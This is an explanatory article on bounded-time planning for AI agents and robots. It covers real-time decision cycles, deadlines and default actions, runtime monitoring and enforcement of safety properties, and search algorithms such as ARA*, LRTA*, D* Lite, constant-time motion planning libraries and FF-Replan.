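# Bounded-time planning for AI agents and the continuous checking of their decisions

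## The decision cycle, the deadline and what there is to check

Bounded-time planning must return a usable decision within a stated limit of time or computation. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, a chess program playing on a clock, or a large language model that operates other software. An agent needs bounded-time planning whenever its surroundings can change while it computes. It often cannot search until it finds the best possible action, because an action that was best a moment ago may now be useless or dangerous.

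Hurried decisions are sometimes wrong, so designers add programs that check the planner's decisions while the agent runs. Some only report a problem, while others block or replace an action before it takes effect. Checking also takes time, and the checks and the planner must often share the same fraction of a second.

### Two agent loops

Much of the theory of planning assumes that nothing happens while the agent computes. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) points out that researchers maintain this assumption with what are essentially tricks, either pausing the simulator during each decision or making sure that the decision takes negligible time. The assumption suits board games but fails in any environment that changes on its own.

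Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, write out the usual loop and its real-time counterpart as a few lines of code each. In words, the two look like this:

| Step | The world waits | The world advances every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent receives the current state | The agent receives the current state |
| Compute | The agent computes for as long as it needs | The agent computes until the cycle ends |
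| Act | The agent's chosen action goes to the world | The chosen action goes to the world if it is ready; if not, the default action goes instead |
| Advance | The world moves to its next state | The world moves to its next state in either case |

The fixed interval in the right-hand column is the decision cycle. If the planner has produced nothing by the end of the cycle, the system applies a default action. Wen and colleagues built three games that work this way. In *Freeway*, where the agent crosses lanes of traffic, and in *Snake*, the default is to keep moving in the same direction. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, the default is to stand idle. They measured the cycle in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates one after another, so that the results would not depend on the computer's speed.

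An agent that reasoned at length across several cycles scored 0.92 out of 1 when each cycle lasted 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it lasted 4,000, because it was executing plans for situations that had already passed. An agent that answered within every cycle kept its score as the cycles shortened, but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Running both kinds of reasoning in parallel reduced each decline but did not eliminate it. The models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are now old, and a model that is faster or uses fewer tokens would fit more useful reasoning into the same cycle. That would change the point at which performance starts to fall, but the trade-off would remain because it comes from the decision loop itself.

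Training in the left-hand loop, where the world waits for the agent, is poor preparation for the right-hand loop, where it does not. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on games that waited for it, then tested it on versions that kept advancing. When they cut the cycle from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost at least 97% of its reward. With a 50-token cycle, its reward on the *Snake* tasks used in training was 0.02, compared with 0.55 after training in the advancing version. They also note that the right-hand loop becomes the left-hand one if the cycle is long enough for every computation to finish. Whether a problem counts as real-time therefore depends on the speeds of both the world and the planner.

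### What a late decision costs

Engineers sort deadlines by what happens when a system misses one. A system must never miss a hard deadline, because a single miss may be catastrophic, but it can occasionally miss a soft one. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (2024), a study of how often real-time systems run late, adds firm deadlines, which a system can survive missing although the late result has no value. When firm deadlines are treated separately, soft deadlines are only those for which a late result still has some value.

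Sometimes there is no deadline, but an action loses value the longer it is delayed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of keeping a taxi waiting. They formally treat both deadlines and this gradual loss as ways in which the value of an action depends on when it happens. They concede that the loss cannot continue at a constant rate for ever, because the stakes of any real decision are finite, but a constant rate is a reasonable approximation over short periods. They also describe a mail-sorting machine that must send each piece to a bin before the next one arrives. The pieces arrive at random times, so the machine has a real deadline whose timing is unknown in advance.

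A deadline in the outside world can pass while an agent is still searching for a plan. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that has to serve dinner at a set hour. If it waits until its plan is complete before putting water on to boil, it may not have time to cook. Their other example is a car with a truck reversing towards it. The car should probably get out of the way now and work out its route later.

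How much a missed cycle matters depends largely on the default action. Control engineers have long had to choose one. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes safety analyses in which the system discards the late computation and keeps the actuator, the part that moves the machine, at its previous value. Holding the previous value is harmless for a car on a straight road, but it can put the car in a ditch in a bend. A designer who calls a default action safe has to specify the states in which it is safe and account for several misses in a row.

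### States, actions and uncertain effects

The usual model for decisions with uncertain effects is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and rewards R:

M = (S, A, P, R), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) illustrate the idea in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* with an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. When it tries to move to a neighbouring room, it might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. This is an assumption about the model, and a modeller can often make it true by adding more information to the state.

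Ramstedt and Pal use this approach to represent real time in an MDP. In their version of the real-time loop, the agent has one time step to choose an action, and the world advances by that step before the action takes effect. They therefore define the state as the current situation in the world paired with the action already chosen but not yet applied. They prove that an agent acting on these pairs in a world that pauses while the agent chooses behaves just as it would in the original world in real time. Existing methods therefore apply, but a standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, did worse on the enlarged problem, apparently because it had to learn from data how the pending action passes through the state. The construction also assumes that a decision fits into one step, so a slower planner has to split its computation into stages.

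The office robot cannot tell whether mail has arrived unless it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of observations Ω and their probabilities O:

M = (S, A, P, R, Ω, O), where O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent no longer knows its state. At best, it can maintain a probability for each state it might be in and choose its actions based on those probabilities.

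A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or for every history of actions and observations when the state is hidden:

π(s) = a, or π(h) = a for a history h.

A plan, in the narrow sense, is a sequence of actions fixed in advance:

a₀, a₁, …, a_{H−1}.

Boutilier and colleagues use "plan" and "policy" interchangeably, as many authors do, but the difference matters under time pressure. A fixed sequence of actions is usually quicker to find, but it doesn't specify what to do if one of them fails. A full policy does, but it requires computing actions for many states the agent will never visit.

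The number H is the horizon, the number of decisions that the agent takes into account. With a finite horizon, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards:

E[R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})].

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) distinguishes finite-horizon from infinite-horizon problems. A short horizon saves computation but misses later consequences. In the game Snake, an agent that looks only one move ahead goes for the nearest apple, even if that leaves it trapped a few moves later.

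### A robot at an aisle

In a small example invented for calculation, a delivery robot in a warehouse stands at the edge of an aisle that vehicles use. It can cross directly or take a detour.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision cycle | 100 ms |
| Duration of a crossing | 1 cycle |
| Probability that the crossing succeeds | 0.9 |
| Probability that the robot stalls in the aisle | 0.1 |
| Probability that a vehicle hits a stalled robot | 0.2 |
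| Collision risk of one crossing | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Detour | 4 cycles, no collision risk |
| Cost of a collision | 200 cycles |
| Extra delay from a stall | 0 cycles |

A real stall would lose time even without a collision, and a real robot would need more than a tenth of a second to cross an aisle. The example ignores both facts to keep the arithmetic short. A crossing then averages 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5 cycles and the detour is 4, so the detour is better by one cycle.

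The figure of 200 cycles is a value judgement. At 100 ms a cycle, it equals 20 seconds, which is a plausible equivalent for a dented crate but an absurd one for an injured worker. A planner that minimises expected cost will use whatever figure its designer enters.

### In time, good and safe

For any decision the robot makes, we can ask whether it was made in time, whether it was good and whether it was safe. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. We can answer the first with a clock.

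An excellent decision is no use if it comes too late. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that is certain to choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. The program is perfect if judged only by the move it would eventually make, but it loses every game because it runs out of time.

Judging whether a decision was good requires a model and a scale of values, since the outcome alone is weak evidence. Crossing is the worse choice according to the numbers in the table, even when the robot arrives unharmed. But about 98 of every hundred crossings end without a collision, so an observer who saw only a few would probably conclude that crossing was the better choice.

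A safety property is a requirement whose every violation can be recognised from a finite stretch of behaviour. Bollig (2026) defines this formally in *Runtime Verification*. If an infinite sequence of events w violates the requirement φ, then w has a finite beginning u such that every continuation of u also violates φ. "The robot never collides" is a safety property, and u ends at the collision. "The robot eventually delivers its parcel" is not one, because however long the robot has been on its way, it may still deliver. Adding a time limit, as in "the robot delivers within 600 cycles", makes it a safety property, because a failure to deliver can be recognised by the end of cycle 600. "An action is ready at the end of every cycle" is also a safety property, so a program can check punctuality with the same tools as collisions.

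Requirements about probability do not fit the definition. Suppose the risk of collision in the warehouse must be at most 0.01 per crossing. The crossing in the table breaks this rule, but no single run can show that, because a collision and a safe trip are both possible whether the risk is 0.01 or 0.02. The evidence has to come from the model or from many crossings.

### Before deployment, during execution, before the effect

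A requirement can be checked before the robot moves. In model checking, the classic form of such verification, a program examines a model of the system and decides whether the requirement holds on every possible execution. For the aisle, it would find the sequence cross, stall, collision, and so reject "never collides" for any policy that ever crosses. A policy that always takes the detour would pass. The result covers all executions, including those no test would reach, and the analysis can run overnight because it happens outside the decision cycle. Its weakness is that the model may be inaccurate. Bollig notes that a model may stand in for unknown behaviour by allowing more than can really happen, which makes the verdict misleading. Leaving out something that can happen is worse for safety. If vehicles also use the detour but the model omits them, the policy that always takes the detour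 still passes.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system as it runs and reports whether a property is violated, satisfied or still undecided. It can work without a model of the system, but it covers only what has happened so far. Bollig treats monitoring and advance analysis as complementary, with the analysis used to construct the monitor and establish what it can detect. A correct monitor can still report a problem too late. A monitor for "never collides", for example, can raise its alarm at the moment of impact. To be useful at the aisle, it would have to report the stall while there is still time to act.

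Enforcement means changing or blocking an action so that it does not violate a property. In the right-hand loop above, this should happen after the planner proposes an action and before the world next changes. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) adds a second model at this point in an agent built on a language model. The second model labels each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy before the agent executes it, and can rewrite both the action and the reasoning behind it. It is designed to help the agent make progress on its task, not to check safety, but a safety check could be added at the same point.

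Enforcement has to account for both the deadline and the default action. If the check takes 10 ms of the robot's 100 ms cycle, the planner has 90 ms left, and a check that overruns also counts as a missed deadline. When the check blocks an action, the robot needs another action to take instead. It can wait at the edge of the aisle, but if the check blocks every movement while the robot is in the middle, the robot stalls there, and a vehicle hits a stalled robot one time in five.

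## Search and re-planning that return an answer by the deadline

The warehouse robot's planner has 90 ms in each cycle to find a route. We assume for now that every action does exactly what the model predicts, so planning is a search through a graph whose points are states and whose edges are actions. Each edge has a positive weight, such as time or distance. The best plan is the path to the goal with the lowest total weight, but finding it in a large graph can take far longer than 90 ms.

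Planners have several ways around this. They can find a poor path quickly and improve it, look only a few moves ahead, repair an old path, or do most of the work before the robot starts. These methods promise different things:

| Method | Promise about time | Promise about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anytime search | An answer is ready at any moment after the first path appears | At most a known multiple of the optimum |
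| Real-time heuristic search | A fixed amount of computation per move | A loose limit on the total distance travelled |
| Incremental repair | None, though repair is usually faster than a new search | Optimal once the repair finishes |
| Precomputation | A fixed limit on every query | None |

### Weighted A* and Anytime Repairing A*

A* is the standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. For each state s, it stores g(s), the length of the shortest path found so far from the start to s. A heuristic h(s) estimates the remaining distance to the goal, for example as the straight-line distance on a map. A* repeatedly removes the state with the smallest f(s) = g(s) + h(s) from a queue and expands it by examining its neighbours. If the path through s is a shorter way to reach a neighbour, A* lowers that neighbour's g and puts the neighbour in the queue. When A* removes the goal from the queue,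 the path to it is optimal, provided that h never overestimates.

Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a factor ε greater than 1:

f(s) = g(s) + ε·h(s).

The search now favours states that appear close to the goal, so it usually expands far fewer states. The path it finds costs at most ε times the optimum.

The proof is short. Let C be the cost of a cheapest path. Until the search reaches the goal, the queue always contains some state s on that path whose g(s) is already correct. If d(s) is the true cost from s to the goal, then g(s) + d(s) = C. Because h(s) is at most d(s),

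f(s) = g(s) + ε·h(s) ≤ ε·(g(s) + d(s)) = ε·C.

The algorithm always removes the state with the smallest f, so when it removes the goal, the goal's f is at most ε·C. Because h is zero at the goal, the goal's f equals the cost of the path found, so that cost is also at most ε·C.

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment, and the longer it has run, the better its answer. A simple way to build one is to run weighted A* with a large ε, then restart with smaller values down to 1, but each restart repeats most of the work. Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, avoids this repetition by keeping the g values from one search to the next.

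Within a single search, ARA* expands each state at most once. If it later finds a path that gives an already expanded state a lower g, it records the new value and puts the state on a separate list. Once the search for the current ε is complete, ARA* moves the listed states into the queue, lowers ε and continues. It expands a state again only if that state's g has fallen since its last expansion. The bound still holds even though each search expands a state at most once, because the last inequality in the proof only requires g(s) to be within a factor ε of its correct value.

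On a small grid, Likhachev and colleagues compare ARA* with separate searches for ε = 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The separate searches expand 13, 15 and 20 cells, a total of 48. ARA* expands 13, 1 and 9, a total of 23.

ARA* can also report a tighter bound than ε. The cost of the path it has found is an upper limit on the optimal cost, and the smallest g(s) + h(s) among the states still awaiting expansion is a lower limit. If the path costs 60 and the lower limit is 50, the path costs at most 1.2 times the optimum, even if ε was 2.

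The main test of ARA* was a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion states. With ε = 3, ARA* found a first path in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal path ran out of memory. In a slightly simpler setting, the optimal search finished in 5.3 minutes. ARA* reached the same optimum in 5.5 minutes, after producing a long series of intermediate answers, so being interruptible added only about 4% to the search time.

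The guarantee was much weaker when the arm had 20 joints. After 90 seconds, ARA* guaranteed only that the cost of its path was at most 14.9 times the optimum. The path may have been much better than that, but a user who stopped the search then could not have known whether it was.

ARA* doesn't guarantee a first path by any particular time. Its first search expands each state at most once, which limits the work, but a limit of 3 billion expansions is too high to help a robot with 90 ms to plan. If ARA* hasn't found a path by the deadline, the robot still needs its default action.

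### Performance profiles and contract algorithms

A performance profile describes how good an algorithm's answer is likely to be after a given amount of computing time. Engineers usually build one by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answers at regular intervals.

A harder version of the six-joint problem penalized movement of the joints near the base more heavily, which made the heuristic less informative. ARA* began with ε = 10 and reached a bound of 4.5 in 11.7 seconds, while repeated weighted A* searches took 27.4 minutes to reach the same bound. After 30 minutes, ARA* had only lowered the bound to 3.92. Improvement usually slows in this way, though a single problem is not enough to establish a profile. A planner needs the profile to decide whether to stop, as discussed in "Choosing how long to deliberate".

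A contract algorithm needs a time allowance set in advance and guarantees an answer only at the end of it. One example is a route planner that uses a coarse map when given one second and a fine map when given eight. If someone stops the fine search after seven seconds, it may not have found a route.

Any contract algorithm can become interruptible if a scheduler runs it repeatedly with longer and longer allowances and keeps the latest finished answer. Doubling the allowance gives this schedule:

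| Allowance of the run | Time at which it finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 15 |

The worst moment to stop is just before a run finishes. Just before time 15, the best finished run had 4 units. With advance notice the algorithm could have used all 15, so the schedule has lost a factor of 15/4 = 3.75. Just before time 31 the loss is 31/8 = 3.875. In general, while the run of length 2ᵏ is about to finish, the loss is

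(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which tends to 4.

If each run is r times as long as the one before, the loss tends to r²/(r − 1). That is 4.5 for r = 1.5, 4.5 again for r = 3, and smallest at r = 2, where it is 4. Irregular schedules do no better. Let Tₖ be the time at which run k finishes, with each run longer than the last. To keep the loss at or below some number c, the schedule must satisfy

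Tₖ₊₁ ≤ c·(Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁).

With rₖ = Tₖ₊₁/Tₖ, the condition becomes rₖ ≤ c·(1 − 1/rₖ₋₁). If c is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than rₖ₋₁ by at least 2√c − c. The ratios would therefore fall by at least that amount at each step and eventually drop below 1, which is impossible because each run finishes later than the one before.

The factor of four applies to time, not quality. Once the first run has finished, the answer available at time t is at least as good as the one a contract algorithm would return if given about t/4. If the performance profile is nearly flat by t/4, little quality is lost. A processor four times as fast would also make up for the extra time needed. The argument assumes one processor and runs that share no work. ARA* reuses work between its searches, which is how its overhead on the robot arm could be 4% rather than several hundred percent.

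### Real-time heuristic search

A robot doesn't have to find a whole path before it moves. In *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1990), Richard Korf proposed searching a fixed distance ahead, making one move, and then searching again from the new position. His Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*, corrects the heuristic as it goes. In its simplest form, the agent does the following in each state s:

1. For every available action, it adds the action's cost to the heuristic value of the state that the action leads to.
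2. It replaces h(s) with the smallest of these sums: h(s) ← min over a of [c(s, a) + h(s′)].
3. It takes the action that gave the smallest sum.

The work per move depends on the number of actions, not the size of the map. A designer can therefore fit the computation into any decision cycle long enough for one such step, and can use a deeper search if time allows.

The update in step 2 stops the agent from moving back and forth between the same states forever. Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, with its destination one cell away on the other side of the wall. The straight-line estimates for the three corridor cells, starting from the closed end, are 1, 2 and 3, and each move costs 1. If the estimates never changed, the robot would step out to the second cell, find the first cell more promising than the third, and step back in, again and again. With LRTA*, the robot raises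 the first cell's estimate to 1 + 2 = 3 as it leaves. From the second cell, going back and going on now look equally good. If the robot goes back, it raises the first cell's estimate to 5 as it leaves again, and then continues from the second cell to the third.

LRTA* always reaches the goal in a finite map where every state can reach it. The proof uses the sum of the heuristic values of all states except the agent's current one. When the agent moves from s to s′, this sum gains the new h(s), which equals c(s, a) + h(s′), and loses h(s′), so it rises by c(s, a), the cost of the move.

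The total cannot rise for ever. If the estimates start at or below the true costs, the update keeps them there, because the true cost from s is the smallest sum of an action's cost and the true cost from the next state. The distance travelled is therefore at most the sum of the true costs from all states, minus the starting total. On a map of 1,000 cells, each up to 1,000 moves from the goal, this limit could be as high as a million moves. LRTA* guarantees that the agent moves on time and eventually arrives, but guarantees very little about the length of the first trip. If the agent keeps its corrected estimates and keeps repeating the trip, it eventually settles on a cheapest path.

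Korf's other algorithm, Real-Time A* (RTA*), stores the second-smallest sum in the state that the agent leaves, because an agent that returns will probably try the next-best option. In the corridor, the first cell has only one exit, so RTA* gives it an infinite value when the robot leaves, and the robot never goes back in. But the stored values can exceed the true distances to the goal, so they are unreliable on a later trip from a different start.

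Dead ends break the guarantee for both algorithms, because the true cost from a state with no route to the goal is infinite and the total therefore has no upper bound. A robot that rolls down a one-way ramp into a locked yard can keep correcting its estimates forever without getting out. A short search may not give any warning of a dead end. For example, a vehicle may be going too fast to stop before an obstacle just beyond its search depth.

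In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2018), Cserna, Doyle, Ramsdell and Ruml describe methods that spend part of each search looking for a route to a state known to be safe, such as one in which a vehicle has stopped. If the agent only takes actions that leave such a route open, it can follow the route whenever the next search fails. This guarantee holds only in domains where the planner can recognise safe states and find routes to them in the time available. Looking for safe routes also leaves less time to search for the goal.

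### Repairing an old plan

Suppose a fallen crate blocks part of the robot's optimal route. Most of what the planner calculated about the warehouse is still true. Lifelong Planning A* (LPA*), which Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev introduced in the early 2000s, keeps those results and recalculates only what the crate has affected.

LPA* stores two numbers for each state. One is the familiar g(s). The other, called rhs(s), is what g(s) ought to be according to the state's neighbours:

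rhs(s) = min over predecessors s′ of [g(s′) + c(s′, s)].

After a complete search, g and rhs are equal for every state that matters to the route. When the weight of an edge changes, LPA* recalculates rhs for the state at the end of that edge. If the result differs from g, the state goes into the queue. If g is too high, the algorithm lowers it to rhs. If g is too low, the algorithm first sets it to infinity, because other states may depend on the old value, and recalculates it later. Each correction can put neighbouring states into the queue. The process stops when the goal's g and rhs are equal and no state left in the queue could lead to a shorter path.

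LPA* measures distances from a fixed start, which is awkward for a robot that moves. D* Lite, also by Koenig and Likhachev, searches backwards from the goal, so g(s) becomes the distance from s to the goal and stays valid wherever the robot goes. Searching from the goal also suits robots because their sensors mostly detect nearby obstacles, which usually leave most distances to the goal unchanged. The heuristic estimates the distance from the robot, so the planner would normally have to re-sort its queue after each move. D* Lite avoids this by adding a running correction to the priorities of new entries.

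The saving disappears if the crate falls next to the goal and blocks the only short way in. Every distance calculated through that spot is then wrong. The algorithm may have to expand a state twice, once to discard its old value and once to set the new one, whereas a fresh A* search with a consistent heuristic expands it at most once. Repair can therefore take longer than starting again. LPA* and D* Lite find an optimal path if they finish, but they aren't guaranteed to finish by a deadline.

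"Anytime Dynamic A\*" (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2005) combined incremental repair with the decreasing ε of ARA\*. The planner can accept a looser bound when time is short, and it repairs its previous solution when the map changes. "Planning Long Dynamically-Feasible Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles" (Likhachev and Ferguson) used anytime incremental search to plan manoeuvres for vehicles travelling at high speed. This approach lets a user control solution quality and reuse earlier work, but it does not guarantee a first path by a fixed time.

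Repairing the old plan isn't always better than searching for a new one. *Replanning for Situated Robots* (Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, 2019) recounts a dispute about which better preserves stability. Fox and colleagues argued in 2006 that repair tends to keep the new plan close to the old one, which helps when other robots or people have arranged their own work around it. Cushing and Kambhampati had argued in 2005 that a new search can do the same if it charges a penalty for breaking commitments. The penalty makes the planner weigh stability against the benefits of a different plan.

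Cashmore and colleagues focus more on where the new plan should start. Many planners describe a drive from A to B by deleting the fact "at A" when the drive begins and adding "at B" when it ends. If something goes wrong halfway, the model has no location for the robot. The robot will also have moved by the time the planner finishes.

They solve this by giving the planner a starting situation that changes on a schedule. In one of their examples, an agent must mend a fuse by the light of its last match, which burns for 10 seconds. The repair fails after 2 seconds, so the new planning problem specifies that the light will go out in 8 seconds. The agent must both plan and carry out the second repair in that time. While it plans, the agent finishes the actions already under way but starts no others from the old plan, since any of them might lead to a dead end.

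Finishing an action can be pointless, as when a rover driving to a rock detects that its drill is broken. Cashmore and colleagues therefore add a program that proposes ways of interrupting an action, such as driving from the current position to a nearby waypoint. The planner accounts for how the duration of such a detour depends on when it begins. They tested the approach on a real robot making office deliveries and in a simulated factory competition. It did better than a planner that could start only from a static state, both with deadlines and with several robots working together. Because it relies on estimates of the remaining planning time, it makes a timely plan more likely but does not guarantee one.

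### Constant-time planning at a conveyor belt

A robot that does much the same task all day can do nearly all of its planning beforehand. Islam, Salzman and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Constant-time Planning and Replanning for Real-time Grasping Objects*, applied this to a robot arm that picks objects off a moving conveyor belt. They call their approach constant-time motion planning. Real-time heuristic search also limits the time per decision, but their planner returns a complete motion to the goal.

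The belt moves at 0.2 metres per second. The camera's first estimate of an object's position is often wrong because the object is still far away, and by the time the estimate is good, the arm may not have enough time left to reach the object. The arm therefore has to start early and change its motion as better estimates arrive.

A table with a precomputed path for every case would be impractically large. Islam and colleagues divide the possible positions and orientations of an object into steps of 1 cm and 10 degrees, which gives 7,200 goals, so the first move alone needs 7,200 paths. The estimate may change while the arm is following any of them, so every point where the arm might re-plan needs another 7,200 paths, and the same is true of every such point on those new paths. With eight time steps, the number of paths is on the order of 7,200⁸, or about 7 × 10³⁰.

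Their offline phase takes advantage of the similarity between paths to nearby goals:

1. An ordinary planner, weighted A* in this case, computes a path to one randomly chosen goal. They call this a root path.
2. For every other goal, the program tests whether a search that can jump along the root path reaches that goal within the online time limit. If so, the root path covers the goal.
3. The program picks one of the remaining goals and repeats the process until it has dealt with them all.
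4. It then does the same for the states along the root paths from which the arm might have to re-plan, first checking whether the arm can simply switch to an existing root path.

Nine root paths covered 7,197 of the 7,200 goals. The computation took 2,534 seconds, about 42 minutes. When the planner also had to stay within the motors' torque limits, it needed 18 root paths from the starting position, and the computation took about 7 hours.

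Online, the program looks up the root path for the new goal and runs one short search. Both the number of lookups and the search time have fixed limits. Islam and colleagues set the total time limit at 0.2 seconds. The planner begins from the state that the arm will have reached 0.2 seconds later and aims for where the object will be by then. If the planner finishes early, the arm waits until the 0.2 seconds have passed.

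A time limit alone means little because, as Islam and colleagues point out, a program that always answers "no path" also meets it. They therefore also prove that the planner finds a path to every goal that the offline planner could reach in the 10 seconds they allowed it. The proof relies on the online search repeating what it did offline, so a search that finished within the limit offline might not do so online if the computer is slower or busier.

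In 50 simulated trials, the planner took 0.085 seconds on average and succeeded every time. A trial counted as a success if the planner re-planned at least once after the camera's estimates had become accurate; a simulated gripper didn't have to hold on to anything. An ordinary weighted A* search succeeded in none of the trials when it had 0.5 or 1 second, and in 18% when it had 2 seconds. The best alternative, which reused a few earlier paths but had no time guarantee, reached 80% with 2 seconds. In an earlier conference version, Islam and colleagues reported a success rate of 92%, with some goals unreachable during the runs. Preprocessing took roughly 3.5 hours, and the result took up less than 20 megabytes.

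On the real robot the success rate was lower:

| Strategy | Objects picked up | When the camera was accurate | When it was inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-plan at every new estimate | 69% | 83% | 57% |
| Plan once, from the first estimate | 16% | 67% | 0% |
| Plan once, from a late estimate | 35% | 56% | 24% |

The overall figures slightly exaggerate the benefit of re-planning because the camera also happened to be accurate more often in the re-planning trials, but re-planning did better in both of the right-hand columns. The remaining failures show the limits of a planning guarantee. Even when a plan arrives on time and is correct for the position it was given, the gripper can miss because the object is somewhere else.

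### Larger libraries and their limits

Later planners extend the method to situations that a list of discrete cases doesn't describe well. *COVER* (Ilampooranan and Chamzas, 2025) handles obstacles that may stand anywhere in a given space, such as other packages on a shelf. Earlier fixed-time planners divided obstacle positions into a grid, and some required all the obstacles to be identical. For each stored arm motion, COVER computes every obstacle position that would block it. The boundaries of these blocked areas divide the shelf into regions, and all positions within one region block the same motions. The program can then check whether each of the finitely many combinations of regions leaves at least one path open.

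Where no existing path is open, COVER searches for a single new path that avoids every obstacle position in the region. This is stricter than necessary, since each position might have a usable path of its own. Splitting the region further could find those paths, but Ilampooranan and Chamzas leave this out to limit computation. COVER may therefore finish with some arrangements unresolved. It reports the share of possible arrangements it has verified, and in tests with a seven-joint arm that share was larger than for earlier fixed-time planners, especially when the obstacles differed in size.

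*COAD* (Shiyas, Zhong and Chamzas, 2026) extends the guarantee from a grid of goals to a continuous range. A gripper position that works for a box usually still works if the box is a few millimetres to the left. Each gripper position therefore covers a small region of box positions, and a finite number of regions covers the whole table. The planner divides the range into cells that each lie inside one region, and checks offline that the path is clear for every box position in the cell. Online, it rounds the box's coordinates to find the cell, retrieves a root path and bends it towards the goal. The fastest of the three versions takes 50 to 90 microseconds. In each simulated setting where their libraries fitted in memory, all three succeeded on all 1,000 random queries.

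The proof that a cell lies inside one region is exact when the object is a box that can only change position and turn about a vertical axis. For objects that can tilt or have moving parts, Shiyas and colleagues choose the cell size by testing sample positions, which is weaker evidence. Memory use also grows quickly. A seven-joint arm at a conveyor needed 13,974 cells, which the program covered with 179 root paths. When the arm had to reach for a microwave oven whose position and door angle both varied, there were 6.4 million cells. Storing a path for each cell would have taken more than 32 gigabytes, and even the fastest compressed version stored 553,801 paths.

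A library is also less necessary when ordinary search is fast. Shiyas and colleagues compared their library method, COAD, with a planner that starts from scratch but uses a processor's vector instructions to check many positions at once. The from-scratch planner was faster in some of the easier scenes, but in the more cramped ones it was slower and sometimes failed. It also has no fixed time limit. It may be the better choice for a robot that can tolerate an occasional late plan, because it needs no preprocessing or advance knowledge of the scene.

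A path to an object is useful only if the robot can then grasp the object. In *Constant-Time Planning for Chaining Collision-free Motion to Manipulation Behaviors*, Gandotra, Mishani and colleagues (2025) therefore test the grasp or insertion offline as well. If its outcome is predictable, they simulate it once. For mounting a wheel on a hub, a learned skill with random outcomes, they run 256 trials and store the plan only if the results show a success rate of at least 90%. They make each test strict enough that, with 95% confidence, every plan in the library meets this standard. Such a strict test is feasible with 256 trials because a skill with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all of them only about twice in a trillion sets of trials.

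In simulation, the planner answered in less than a millisecond and succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of feasible cases. On real robots, every plan it returned worked, in 50 trials each of grasping and plug insertion and 20 of wheel mounting. But it returned no plan for 15% to 20% of requests because it had none that met the standard. The largest wheel-mounting library took 22.4 hours to compute and covered 24 litres, about the size of a small suitcase. The robot needs a new library if someone moves the shelf.

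## Planning in limited time when actions can go wrong

The search methods above need a model that predicts exactly what each action will do. The warehouse robot's crossing doesn't fit such a model, because one attempt in ten ends in a stall. An MDP can represent the stall, and in principle the robot could compute a full policy before it starts work. But the standard methods for computing one take time at least proportional to the number of states, and ten robots that can each be in any of 1,000 places have 10³⁰ joint states.

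An online planner chooses an action for the current state only, but it still can't examine every possible future. With two actions and two outcomes per action, looking ten steps ahead produces about a million branches, and twenty steps produces about a trillion. The methods below differ in which branches they leave out, and that determines how far we can trust the action they have chosen by the deadline.

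### Ignoring the odds and re-planning

The crudest approach is to pretend that nothing is random. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a planner that works as follows:

1. It replaces each random action with a deterministic one that always has the original action's likeliest outcome.
2. It uses FF, a fast deterministic planner, to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
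3. It follows the sequence until it reaches a state that the plan did not predict, and then plans again from there.

At the aisle, the most likely outcome is a successful crossing, so the planner compares a cost of 1 for crossing with 4 for the detour and chooses to cross. But the true expected cost of crossing is 5. Re-planning can't correct this mistake, because the robot is already in the aisle when something unexpected happens.

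FF-Replan nevertheless won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most entrants used methods designed for MDPs. Each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at a problem. Fourteen of the problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. In these, a failed action might drop a block or send a truck to the wrong city, but the planner could always recover. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of these 14 problems.

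The original FF-Replan failed every attempt at a travel problem in which each action had only a small chance of taking effect. The most likely outcome of each action was that nothing happened, so the deterministic version of the problem had no solution. A later version of FF-Replan turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs, and it solved the travel problem 30 times out of 30. When Yoon and colleagues ran this version on the problems from the 2006 competition, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. This version would still send the robot across the aisle, because it would choose the outcome in which the robot doesn't stall.

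Both versions do badly when a mistake is irreversible. In one of the 2004 problems, only one of two routes had spare tyres, and a flat tyre without a spare ended the attempt. Each version reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant reached it every time. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that FF-Replan did so well overall partly because most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning with random outcomes.

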